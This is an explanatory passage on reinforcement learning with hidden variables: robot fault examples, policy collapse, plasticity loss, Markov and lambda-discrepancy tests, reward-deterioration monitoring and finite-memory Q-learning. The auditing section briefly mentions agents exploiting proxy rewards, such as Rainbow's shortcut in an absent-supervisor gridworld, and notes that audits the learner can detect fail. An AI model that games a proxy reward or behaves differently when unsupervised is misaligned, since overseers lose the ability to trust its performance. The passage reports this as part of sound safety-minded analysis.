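A larger constant step size speeds up recovery but makes the robot overreact to single faults. The Q-value for the risky option never exceeds 2, so with a step size of 0.1 a single fault lowers it to 0.8 or less. The robot then switches to two trips after every fault, even at the original 2% fault rate, where the risky option is better. It returns to the risky option only after at least two fault-free exploratory trials, which take about 40 steps if it explores with ε = 0.1.

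Continued learning also helps only if the robot sees the penalty. Suppose nobody reports the broken dishes. If the learner counts ⊥ as zero, its Q-value for the risky option falls from 1.96 to 1.6 after the shift. If it skips those updates, the Q-value stays at 2. In both cases the robot keeps carrying everything at once, even though its true average reward is now −0.4.

### Where the jump comes from

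A frozen policy's average return can fall gradually. If the fault probability rises steadily from 2% to 20% over 1,000 days, the average reward for the risky option falls by about 0.002 a day. On day 352 it drops below the safe option's reward, but the decline that day is no larger than on any other.

This gradual decline is typical. The expected return of a frozen policy is a weighted average of its returns with and without the fault, so it changes in proportion to the fault probability. The same is true of longer tasks if the hidden variable stays fixed during each episode. So if the *average* return of a frozen policy drops suddenly, either the probability has jumped or something in the world has crossed a threshold. A single reward of −10 is not evidence of either, because the robot drops a load about once in 50 trips even with the arm in its original condition.

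A learner that is still updating can suddenly change its behavior on its own, because a tiny change in an estimate can reverse the greedy choice. When the risky option's Q-value drops from 1.001 to 0.999, a robot with ε = 0.1 goes from choosing it 95% of the time to 5%.

In the example with a sudden shift, the average reward falls from 1.72 to −0.33 when the joint loosens, and this jump in the greedy choice brings it back up to 0.93. If the fault probability instead rises slowly enough for the Q-value to track it, the greedy choice switches when both options give an average reward of about 1, so the robot's behaviour changes abruptly but its return does not.

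A switch does harm when the Q-values are in the wrong order for the behaviour that follows. This can happen if the robot gathered its data while behaving differently, or if a neural network's estimates are inaccurate.

### Wear that training never reaches

Now suppose that the fault depends on wear. The joint works for the first 300 loads carried in one trip, then slips on every later one until somebody services the arm. The simulator starts each training episode with a new arm, and an episode lasts only 200 choices. The fault never occurs in training, so the Q-value for the risky option converges to 2, which is the correct average for the training data.

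In a real house, the robot earns 2 on each of the first 300 loads and −10 on every load after that. Over 1,000 loads without a service, it averages −6.4 per load. Its policy and Q-values can stay the same throughout. Neither more training nor a test with the same 200-choice episodes would have helped.

The robot's own work causes this failure, whereas a shift in the world can happen regardless of what the robot does. If the robot made two trips half the time, it would reach the limit after about 600 choices instead of 300.

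Small changes in the length of the training episodes can also reverse what the robot learns. If it always takes the risky option, its reward averages 2 in episodes of 300 choices. In episodes of 328 choices, the 28 dropped loads bring the average down to 0.98, and the safe option looks better. A robot that could see the wear would do better than either policy by making one trip per load for the first 300 loads and two trips per load after that.

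If the robot keeps learning in the house, the step size again affects how soon it switches. It switches after nine dropped loads with a constant step size of 0.01, but after 910 if its estimate is the average of 10,000 earlier risky choices.

### When exploration is reduced

The learner can also change its own data. In the tiring-action example, an action that looks best under random exploration earns almost nothing once the learner uses it all the time. The hidden fault can behave the same way.

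Suppose the joint overheats with use, so that the fault probability is 10% multiplied by the share of recent loads that the robot carried in one trip. As long as the risky option is greedy, reducing exploration has these effects:

| ε | Share of risky choices | Fault probability | Average reward for the risky option | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 7.5% | 1.10 | 1.08 |
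| 1/3 | 83% | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 9.5% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the programmer lowers ε gradually from 1 to 0 while the robot keeps learning, the risky option remains the greedy choice for roughly the first two thirds of the schedule. After that, the greedy choice starts to switch back and forth.

If the programmer instead trains the robot with ε = 1, then freezes the policy and sets ε to 0, the average reward soon falls from 1.20 to 0.80. The Q-value for the risky option is still 1.40 because no update has taken place. People usually expect the return to rise when a trained robot stops acting at random.

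*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that such a dependence can have several outcomes. In its examples, the learner goes left or right at the start and then passes through two more states. Going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0. But the approximation has to give the first state on the left the same value as the second on the right, and the first on the right the same value as the second on the left. The algorithm fits these shared values to the states the current policy visits, then makes the policy greedy.

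Let ρ be the probability of going right. The three examples differ only in where the rewards lie along the two paths:

| Estimated value of going left | Estimated value of going right | Left looks better when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3ρ | 1 + ρ | ρ is above ½ | Alternates forever |
| −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | ρ is below ¼ | Keeps whichever policy it reaches first |
| 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | Always | Settles on going left, the worse policy |

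In the first example, a learner that mostly goes right comes to prefer left, and one that mostly goes left comes to prefer right. In the second, a learner that starts by choosing left or right with equal probability settles on going right, so reducing its exploration does no harm. In the third, the learner converges to the worse policy from any start, although the approximation can represent the values along the better path exactly. Young and Sutton also report such failures with neural networks. Nothing in the environment is hidden in these examples, so the aliasing comes entirely from the approximation.

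### A network that keeps changing

Unlike a tabular learner with shrinking step sizes, a deep learner often keeps taking steps of roughly the same size. Its greedy action can keep changing in many states, an effect that Schaul and colleagues measured and called policy churn, even while the return looks flat.

Two late problems have similar names and often occur together. *Policy collapse* is a large fall in performance after earlier success. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity by giving the network an artificial fitting task for a fixed number of steps:

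$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{\text{error before} - \text{error after}}{\text{error before}}$$

A value of 1 means that the network removed all of the error, and 0 means that it removed none.

Loss of plasticity need not cause a collapse on its own, because a network that could no longer change at all would keep its current policy. It becomes a problem when the network has to learn something new. This can happen when a hidden variable shifts. It can also happen in a fixed environment, because the learner's behaviour changes its data and each Q-learning target depends on other estimates. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) lists performance plateaus, overestimated values and insufficient exploration among the consequences of plasticity loss, and calls for more research on its mechanisms.

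Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues give the clearest example of late collapse in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Over 50 million steps, they trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with constant friction between its feet and the floor. Averaged over 30 runs, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, so an experiment stopped at 3 million steps would have looked successful. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

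Most of the network's units became dormant, or almost never active, and the weights grew steadily. In the type of network Dohare and colleagues used in related experiments, a unit that outputs zero for every input passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. When the researchers reinitialised a few of the least-used units during training and slightly limited the growth of the weights, the ant kept improving throughout. Since the task was the same, this suggests that the state of the network caused the collapse.

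In a second experiment they changed the friction every 2 million steps. The standard learner did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. This resembles a hidden variable that shifts after apparent convergence, but they were comparing ways of keeping a network plastic. They did not compare an ant that can sense friction with one that cannot. Both experiments used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and does not learn Q-values. Dohare, Lan and Mahmood also wrote a 2023 workshop paper, *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) cites it and connects collapse in PPO with a loss of variety in the network's internal features. Earlier researchers had found this loss in value-based methods.

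Value-based learners also lose plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had such agents cycle through a sequence of Atari games, in some experiments for up to two billion steps, and the agents lost their ability to learn good policies. However, the change of game is visible on the screen, so nothing important is hidden from the learner.

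### How often performance drops

Late drops in performance are also common on a much shorter timescale. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured them in TD3, a relative of Q-learning for tasks with continuous actions, such as applying torque to a joint. A learner cannot compare every possible torque, so TD3 trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to choose actions with high estimated Q-values.

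One study trained TD3 for 5 million steps on standard simulated robots and tested it regularly. For any given test in the last million steps, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten tests would score at least 50% lower. This figure includes drops from which the learner soon recovered, so it does not mean that 30% of the policies failed permanently.

Published learning curves tend to hide these drops. In the presentation that Fujimoto and colleagues describe as standard, each point averages 1,000 episodes, from ten runs with ten consecutive tests per run and ten episodes per test. If one of the ten runs falls to zero, the curve drops by only 10%.

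Their experiments with a modified TD3 suggest one cause. In single runs with the ant-like robot, large dips in reward coincided with jumps in the estimated values. The critic has little data on rare actions, so it can overestimate their value. Because the actor is trained to favor actions with high estimates, an overestimate can lead it to choose bad actions until the resulting rewards correct the critic. None of the tasks in these experiments has a hidden variable that affects the reward.

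### Runs that differ only by chance

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained a simulated two-legged robot 64 times, changing only the random seed. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which also combines a critic that learns Q-values with an actor. A monitoring program stopped a run if the critic's error or the average size of its Q-values exploded. It stopped 31 of the 64 runs within 80,000 steps, some of them late.

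The Q-values grew gradually before they suddenly exploded. At 15,000 steps, the Q-values of the runs that the program later stopped still had to grow by a median factor of 122, but how fast they had grown by then was a fair indication of which runs would fail soonest. Of the 33 runs that lasted to the end, 30 still had rising Q-values, so most of these had not converged either.

The number of dormant units did not predict which runs would fail. On another task, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant and the robot kept learning. Dormant units alone are therefore poor evidence that a critic is about to fail. These results do not contradict the findings of Dohare and colleagues, who used a different algorithm and trained for hundreds of times as many steps.

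Bu and colleagues deliberately chose harsh conditions, with very wide networks, no normalisation and four updates per step. With smaller standard networks, the Q-values stayed bounded on the same task for 40,000 steps, even with sixteen updates per step. The program stopped any run whose Q-values exploded, so the failure rate measures how often critics diverged, not how often policies learned to walk well and then lost that ability. The experiments also had no hidden variable.

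In other systems, too, chance decides whether a run collapses. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), five of eight runs of the same code collapsed while their validation error kept falling.

### Collapse in methods that learn a policy directly

Some of the clearest recent examples come from methods other than Q-learning. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained bidders in a repeated auction where bids below 5 lose and earn nothing. The most profitable bids are just above 5, so as a learner's bids improve, they move closer to the losing range. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method improved substantially, then fell to almost zero reward and stayed there.

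Once nearly all bids lose, the learner receives almost nothing but zero rewards, so it has little evidence that higher bids would earn more. Near one collapse, the critic also mistakenly valued losing bids above winning ones, which pushed the learner towards losing bids. An ε-greedy Q-learner with a few fixed bids would still try the winning ones at random. Kumar and colleagues do not present the threshold as a hidden variable, and their three runs per setting are enough to show that the collapse happens but not how common it is.

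The collapse also depended on the size of the updates. With a learning rate ten times higher, the policy collapsed much earlier. With one ten times lower, it learned slowly but did not collapse within the 500 rounds of training. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model trained on mathematics problems. With a constant learning rate, the model's reward peaked near step 200 and was close to zero by step 280, while gradually lowering the rate avoided the collapse.

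The robot in the hidden-fault example recovers quickly from a shift because its step size stays large, but in a deep learner large late steps can destroy a good policy. Exploration may interact with this problem. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) studies how the randomness of a PPO policy affects its loss of plasticity.

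### The missing experiment

There is very little direct evidence about value-based deep learners that do well on a task with a hidden reward variable, appear to converge, and then collapse because they keep updating. The hidden-fault calculations show that a shift, wear or reduced exploration can make a policy fail, but they don't involve a neural network. Most studies of late collapse in deep learning use tasks without a hidden variable.

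In the closest study, Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robots and added random noise to either the learner's observations or its actions. Action noise leaves the task Markov because it becomes part of the transition probabilities, but observation noise hides the true state, on which the reward depends. On the two harder tasks, even mild observation noise severely reduced performance, while action noise did so only at higher levels.

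Bordne and Biedenkapp point out that the two noise levels are not comparable, and that observation noise may simply blur the details that matter most for choosing an action. The hidden state may therefore not be the cause of this difference.

Periodically resetting the networks helped on the two harder tasks, and its relative advantage grew with observation noise, as we would expect if noise makes loss of plasticity more harmful. However, the loss of plasticity was greatest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, the main cause of failure was unstable Q-values, which noise made more likely. These findings fit the results of Bu and colleagues better than they fit the idea that a network gradually becomes too rigid to learn.

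The noise in these experiments is new at every step, whereas a loose joint or a worn part can affect many rewards in a row. Bordne and Biedenkapp also study whether an agent can learn the task at all, not why it fails after learning it well.

A direct test would train two DQNs on the same task, only one of which could see the hidden condition. The experimenter would keep training both long after their returns had levelled off, holding the exploration rate and the distribution of the hidden condition fixed. If the DQN that could not see the condition collapsed much more often over many runs, hiding the condition would be contributing to the collapse. If both collapsed equally often, continued updating would be enough to explain it.

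## How can a hidden dependence be detected?

An experimenter can compare a learner that sees the hidden condition with one that does not. The owner of a real robot usually has only a log of observations, actions and rewards, and has to search it for signs of a hidden condition.

A hidden variable that never varied while the robot was collecting the log cannot be detected from the log. For example, the simulator that started every 200-choice episode with a new arm produced exactly the same data as it would have with an arm immune to wear. Rare variation is also hard to detect. If the robot's joint slips on 2% of the loads it carries in one trip, the robot must carry 149 loads that way to have a 95% chance of at least one slip, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. A robot that prefers two trips and tries one trip on only 5% of its choices needs about 3,000 choices to carry that many.

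A log with many slips may still show no sign of a hidden variable, because slips that happen at random with a fixed probability look like ordinary randomness in the reward. The hidden variable can be detected only if it makes the past useful for predicting what comes next, or if its frequency changes.

### Does the past help to predict the future?

A Markov test uses data to check whether knowing the past improves predictions made from the current state and action. Applied researchers often get the state wrong. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found full or partial modelling errors, including unaddressed Markov violations, in 23 of them.

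Shi, Wan and colleagues developed a test for such violations in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020). One of their examples is a game in which a tiger sits behind the left or the right door and never moves. A player who listens hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. If the latest noise came from the left, the next has a 58% chance of coming from the left. That chance rises to 64% if the noise before the latest one also came from the left, and falls to 50% if it came from the right. In a Markov problem, the earlier noise would not change the chance.

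The test uses the present to predict both the next observation and the previous one, then multiplies the two prediction errors. If the present contains everything relevant, the errors are unrelated and their product averages zero. In the tiger game, with left as 1 and right as 0, it averages 0.034. To detect other kinds of dependence as well, Shi and colleagues apply the same idea to complex exponentials of the data:

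$$\left\{e^{i\mu\cdot S_{t+1}}-\hat\varphi(\mu\mid X_t)\right\}\left\{e^{i\nu\cdot X_{t-1}}-\hat\psi(\nu\mid X_t)\right\}$$

*S* is the state, *X* is the state together with the action, and φ̂ and ψ̂ are machine-learning predictions of the two exponentials. The test averages this product for many random choices of μ and ν, and for longer gaps between past and future. It rejects the Markov property if the largest average, after scaling for the amount of data, exceeds a simulated threshold. In a Markov problem, the product has mean zero if either prediction is exact, which limits the effect of small errors in both.

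With enough data, the false-alarm rate approaches the level the user chooses, such as 5%. This guarantee requires accurate enough predictions and a fixed behaviour policy that depends only on the current state. It does not cover data from a Q-learner that is still changing its policy, so the user should freeze the policy before collecting data for the test.

Shi and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 20 diabetes patients whose blood glucose depended on the previous four hours. Across 500 simulations, the false-alarm rate was close to the chosen level in almost all settings, and the test detected real violations more often as the number of patients grew. They also recorded 50 to 200 plays of the tiger game, each with 20 rounds of listening. At a 10% false-alarm level, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost all settings.

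They also applied the test to eight weeks of real data from six patients, with glucose, meals and exercise as the state and insulin as the action. For states covering one, two, three and four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours at the 1% level. A version of Q-learning for logged data then reached an estimated value of −90.8 with one hour of history, −52.6 with four and −54.9 with eight. This is good evidence that one hour is too short, but weak evidence for four in particular, because eight hours did almost as well and a p-value of 0.068 means only that there was no strong evidence against four.

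The test can miss a hidden dependence that affects only the reward. It assumes that the states and the action determine the reward, which the user can arrange by adding each reward to the next state. In the tiring-action example, this makes the enlarged state Markov, because a reward of 0.4 shows that the previous action was *b* and any other reward shows that it was *a*. The test then has nothing to detect, but a Q-learner whose table leaves out the last reward would still fail. A better check in this case is to predict the reward from the inputs to the learner's table and see whether adding the previous action improves the prediction.

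### Two estimates of the same value

A Markov test can also reject because of a dependence that doesn't affect reward. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) instead compares two estimates of how much reward the current policy will collect after a given observation and action.

The *bootstrapped* estimate adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next observation. This resembles the Q-learning update, except that it averages over the policy's next action instead of taking the best one. The *full-return* estimate is the average of the discounted rewards that the learner went on to receive. They are the two ends of a method called TD(λ), with λ = 0 for pure bootstrapping and λ = 1 for full returns. The λ-discrepancy is the typical difference between them:

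$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_\pi^{\lambda=0}(x,a) - Q_\pi^{\lambda=1}(x,a)\right)^2\right]}$$

Q_π is the value of following the current policy π, and the average is over the observations *x* and actions *a* that occur under it. (Any two different values of λ would do.)

In a Markov problem, the expected return after an observation does not depend on how the learner got there. Bootstrapping can therefore replace the rest of each return with the average for the next observation without changing the expected total. Under aliasing, that average mixes several hidden states. If different routes lead to those states in different proportions, the average is wrong for each route.

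Allen and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. A blue or red square at the start indicates which way to turn at the junction, but the corridor and the junction look the same either way. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one −0.1. Suppose the learner always takes the turn that is correct after blue. Without discounting, the full-return estimate for the blue square is 4. The bootstrapped estimate is (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95, because it uses the value of the corridor, which averages over blue and red starts.

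The tiring-action example also has a discrepancy. With a coin-tossing learner and γ = 0.9, the estimates are:

| Action | Bootstrapped estimate | Full-return estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4.55 | 4.325 |
| *b* | 4.45 | 4.675 |

Λ is 0.225, and the two methods give different answers about which action is better. Choosing *a* lowers the expected reward on the next step, and only the full return includes this effect.

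### When the two estimates agree despite aliasing

Sometimes agreement is correct because the aliasing is harmless. If the soil is dry on 70% of days whatever happened before, every route leads to the same mixture of dry and wet soil. Allen and colleagues prove that such a problem is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process.

The two estimates can also agree when there is a hidden dependence. In the "parity check" problem described by Allen and colleagues, the learner sees two colours in succession and then has to turn up or down. Up is correct if the colours belong to the same family, such as red and pink, and down is correct otherwise. Neither colour alone helps predict the correct turn, so every observation has an expected return of zero under both estimates and every policy. A learner that remembered the first colour could still do much better. Allen and colleagues found that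 giving the learner one bit of memory with random contents nearly always exposed the hidden dependence, as did small changes to the starting probabilities. They therefore regard such cases as rare.

When a task ends after one action, there is no next observation, so both estimates equal the average reward. Each choice in the hidden-fault example ends the task, so the λ-discrepancy is zero however often the joint slips.

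Allen and colleagues also prove that if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, almost every policy does. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy picked at random has zero probability of being one. Greedy policies can still be exceptions, because they are normally deterministic and deterministic policies also have measure zero. In the tiring-action example, a learner that always chooses *a* earns 0 at every step, so both estimates are 0 and the discrepancy Λ is 0. If it uses ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, Λ is about 0.19. The check should therefore use data that include some random actions.

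There is no general threshold above which a discrepancy is evidence of aliasing. The theory covers estimates that have converged, and unfinished learning can cause a large discrepancy by itself. After a million updates, the one-state learner with step size 1/*t* would still have a gap of 2.35, although nothing is hidden from it. Function approximation can also make the two estimates converge to different values, even in a Markov problem.

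The experiments are encouraging within these limits. When Allen and colleagues gradually made the T-maze's observations more ambiguous, the discrepancy grew from zero. They mainly use the discrepancy as a training signal for memory, rather than to detect a hidden dependence.

### Watching the rewards after deployment

Neither check can detect a change that happens after the data end. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) addresses this by monitoring the rewards of a trained agent with a fixed policy and comparing them with a reference set from episodes in which the agent worked normally.

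The average reward, the obvious statistic to test, can miss a drop that other statistics would easily detect. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, and both means fall by 0.1. The drop in their sum is only 0.02 standard deviations because the second reward is so noisy. Weighting each reward by one over its variance increases the drop to one standard deviation per episode. After 25 episodes, the drop is 5 standard deviations with this weighting, compared with 0.1 for the plain sum.

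Greenberg and Mannor's basic test does this for all the steps of an episode, and also allows for correlations between them. With *X* for the list of rewards, Σ for their covariance matrix and **1** for a list of ones, it calculates

$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

and raises an alarm if *s* is too low. They prove that no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more drops if the rewards are normally distributed and the drop is equal at every step. A second version looks for drops that affect only some steps.

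To set the threshold, they simulated long runs by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference set, which preserves the dependence between rewards within an episode. They aimed for a 5% chance of a false alarm in a run of 30 or 50 episodes, and the measured rates were close to that. This rate is high for continuous use. If each run of 50 episodes has an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 episodes is 64%.

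They trained agents on a pendulum and two simulated robots, then changed the physics, added noise or raised the control cost. The new tests detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes. The simple average and two standard tests did poorly, and the average missed a tripling of the control cost in the pendulum task. But the basic weighted test missed a change to a longer pendulum, which lowered some rewards while slightly raising the most heavily weighted ones. Running the second version alongside two standard tests gave reasonable results in every case, though with slightly less sensitivity.

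These tests detect lower rewards whatever the cause, so an alarm does not show that a hidden variable is responsible. They also miss any hidden variable that affects only unreported rewards.

### A cumulative-sum test for the loose joint

Greenberg and Mannor's standard tests include a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which handled the correlated rewards in their tasks badly. It suits the hidden-fault example, where each load is a separate event. Suppose the fault probability rises from 2% to 20%. After each risky choice, the test updates a running score:

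$$C_n = \max\left(0,\; C_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{fault probability } 0.20)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{fault probability } 0.02)}\right)$$

A dropped load adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) to the score, and a safe one subtracts 0.20. Before the shift, these changes average −0.15, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the shift, they average about +0.30.

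An alarm threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.21 ensures that false alarms are on average at least 10,000 risky choices apart. After the shift, the score takes about 31 risky choices (9.21/0.298) to reach the threshold. By then the robot has lost about 43 in reward compared with the safe option. A Q-learner whose estimate is a plain average of 10,000 earlier choices needs about 5,430 more choices before it switches. The test is faster because the score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not delay the alarm.

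The same test would also detect the joint that slips on every load after the first 300. Four dropped loads in a row add 4 × 2.30 ≈ 9.21 to the score, enough for an alarm. But if the fault probability rose only to 10%, the score would increase by only 0.05 per choice on average, and detection would take much longer.

All these figures hold only if the robot keeps taking the risky option and somebody reports every outcome. If the owner reports one outcome in five, regardless of the result, the expected delay rises to about 155 choices, and if nobody reports the broken dishes, the alarm never sounds.

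### Validation scores that improve while performance collapses

Spotting a bad policy from logged data would take fewer resources than running it. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* tested whether this works with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict observations and rewards. The training data were 872 episodes in which people landed a simulated spacecraft. The researchers saved the model at 100 points during training. At each step of a landing, a planner tried out sequences of 25 actions in the saved model and carried out the first action of the best sequence. The researchers measured each saved model's average return over 20 landings in the actual simulator.

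Of eight runs that differed only in their random seeds, five collapsed even as the model's error on held-out data kept falling. With the same seed and settings, a run could collapse on one type of graphics card and not on another.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the reward observability fraction could predict the collapse. This fraction is the share of the reward prediction's total sensitivity to the model's internal state that comes from the parts affecting upcoming observations. The revised version withdraws the claim. Within single runs, the correlation between the fraction and the return ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and the original result came from one run at the negative end. The researchers then screened 108 summaries of logged-data measures over 17 runs, and none passed a test corrected for the number of candidates. The best had a correlation of 0.82 in the screening,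 but in twelve new runs its correlations with two measures of collapse were only −0.17 and −0.09.

None of eight runs collapsed on Reacher, a simulated arm task, where the current observation and action explain 99.98% of the variation in reward. They explain only 29% in the landing task, where the large final rewards also depend on simulator flags that the observation leaves out. This difference is suggestive, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so it does not show that partly hidden rewards cause collapse.

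The results apply to Q-learning only by analogy, because the planner did not learn Q-values and the model trained on a fixed set of human data, whereas a Q-learner usually gathers its own. But the two share a weakness, because a Q-learner's update error on stored experience also measures how well its estimates fit old data, and may reveal little about their accuracy in states that a new policy will reach. The paper's recommendation to do a small number of real test runs applies equally well to a Q-learner.

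### Auditing the reward itself

Real test runs help only if they measure the right reward. None of the methods above can detect a consistent proxy. The robot in the shower, for example, sees a reward of 1 at every step, so knowing the past does not help predict the reward, the bootstrapped and full-return estimates are both 10, and the reward never drops. To detect the proxy, somebody has to get the true reward from another source and compare it with the reward the robot received.

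They do not have to do this for every step. If a random sample of 149 steps contains no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of steps have one. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on the size of the mismatch. A mismatch of 12 on 2% of steps changes the average reward by 0.24, but a mismatch of 1,000 would change it by 20.

Suppose the owner never reports dropped loads and the robot receives 2 for every load it carries in one trip. The true fault probability is 20%, and someone inspects a random 5% of loads. Each load then has a 1% chance of being both dropped and inspected, so a 95% chance of finding a dropped load requires 299 loads, of which about 15 are inspected. One such finding proves that the proxy is wrong. If every load were inspected, 14 loads would be enough for the same chance.

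The learner must not be able to detect an audit. An audit limited to supervised episodes would have missed Rainbow's shortcut in the absent-supervisor gridworld.

Audits also have to continue as long as the policy can change, because a robot that has not yet discovered the shower leaves no shower steps to inspect. If the auditors use their results to choose between policies, they need new episodes to measure the one they choose. In the landing study, the best of 20 saved versions of one policy averaged a return of 217 on the episodes used to select it, but 190 on 100 new ones.

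An auditor who makes the same error as the proxy, like the person who believed that robots should shower, will not detect that error no matter how large the sample is.

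## Which methods prevent the failure, and at what cost?

Even when its owner knows that a hidden condition exists, the robot needs a way to handle it. It can remember more of the past, keep learning after deployment, or choose actions that work tolerably well whatever the hidden condition is. All three approaches use the visible reward as if it were the true one, so none of them corrects a consistent proxy. If some rewards go unreported, the robot also needs a reward model.

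### Remembering one action

In the tiring-action example, *a* pays 1 only after a *b*, *b* always pays 0.4, and the learner cannot see which came before. Adding the previous action to the table makes the problem Markov and doubles the table to four cells. With γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning then converges to these values:

| Previous action | Q-value of *a* | Q-value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6.16 | 6.84 |
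| *b* | 7.16 | 6.84 |

The greedy policy alternates and earns 0.7 per step, compared with 0.49 for the best memoryless random policy and 0.4 for the best fixed action. The limits no longer depend on the behaviour policy, so reducing exploration cannot change which action is best. The robot earns 0.675 per step even while exploring with ε = 0.1.

### How long must the window be?

One remembered action is enough here because the hidden variable is the previous action. In other problems, the learner can use a window of the last *N* actions and *N* + 1 observations as its state. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, proved that Q-learning on such windows converges if visits and step sizes meet the same conditions as in their 2024 theorem and the hidden state settles into a unique long-run distribution under the exploration policy.

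The limit is the correct Q-table for an artificial problem. In that problem, the hidden state at the start of every window comes from its long-run distribution, whatever happened before. How much this matters depends on how quickly the events inside the window make the starting guess irrelevant. To measure it, imagine two observers who know the system's probabilities and watch the same window. One begins with the correct guess about the hidden state and the other with the long-run distribution. Let *L*ₜ be the largest expected distance between their conclusions at the end of a window that starts at time *t*. (The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is at most 2.) The expected loss from using the learned policy instead of the best policy with unlimited memory is then at most

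$$\frac{2\,\lVert c\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t$$

where ‖*c*‖∞ is the largest cost of a single step. The bound leaves out the first *N* steps, while the window is still filling up.

Filter stability means that the two observers come to agree. Kara and Yüksel give a sufficient condition for it that someone who knows the system can check. Take the table of transition probabilities for one action, compare two of its rows, and add up the smaller entry in each column. The lowest such total over all pairs of rows and all actions is δ_T. It is 1 if the next hidden state does not depend on the current one, and 0 if, under some action, two hidden states have no possible successor in common. Calculate δ_O in the same way from the observation probabilities. If

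$$f = (1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O) < 1$$

and exploration reaches every one of finitely many hidden states, the loss is at most 4‖*c*‖∞*f*ᴺ/(1 − γ)².

The tiring action has δ_T = 1, because the next hidden state is the action just taken. So *f* = 0, and a window of one action is exact. If instead a loose joint always stays loose and a sound one always stays sound, the two can never lead to the same state. Then δ_T = 0 and *f* is at least 1, so the bound does not shrink however long the window is.

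Even when the condition holds, the bound is small only for long windows. In one of Kara and Yüksel's machine-repair examples, *f* is 0.7, γ is 0.8 and the largest cost is 4, so the bound is 400 × 0.7ᴺ. No policy can cost more than 20 in total, so the bound is uninformative until *N* reaches 9. It falls below 1 at *N* = 17, where two observations and two actions make about 34 billion possible windows. The results were much better in simulations, where the loss fell as the window grew, even in two versions of the problem with *f* above 1.

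Longer windows need more data as well. For the 1/*n* step size, Kara and Yüksel put the number of samples at the order of

$$\frac{(|Y|\,|U|)^{N/(1-\gamma)}}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where |*Y*| and |*U*| are the numbers of observations and actions and ε is the error in the Q-values for that window. In the machine-repair problem, each extra step of memory multiplies this figure by 4⁵, or 1,024. Better step sizes would reduce it, as they do for ordinary tables.

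Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, count how often each window follows another, then plan with the estimated probabilities. For a fixed window length, their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in the finite-sample analyses available for methods that update values directly. The bound still grows exponentially with the window length. They also require every hidden transition and every observation to have a positive probability. Without some condition that makes the process forget its past, they say, a guarantee "seems hopeless", because the decisive event could lie arbitrarily far back.

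These guarantees are loose, as the paper's test problem shows. In it, a hidden state keeps its value with probability 0.95 at each step, and the learner can probe it or bet on it. According to the paper's formula, each extra step of memory reduces the approximation error by 0.25%, so a tenfold reduction takes about 920 more steps. But in the simulation, policies already improved as the memory window grew from one step to five.

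### A clock instead of a memory

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, leave the agent state as it is and let the policy depend on time. A learner with period *L* keeps *L* Q-tables and uses them in rotation. Each update takes the value of the next state from the next table.

The tiring-action robot could use one table for odd steps and another for even steps. Suppose it explores by choosing *a* 80% of the time on odd steps and 20% of the time on even steps. On an odd step, the previous action was usually *b*, so *a* gives an average reward of 0.8 and beats *b*. On an even step, *a* averages only 0.2, so *b* is better. The greedy policy therefore alternates between the two actions and earns 0.7 per step, while tracking only whether the step is odd or even.

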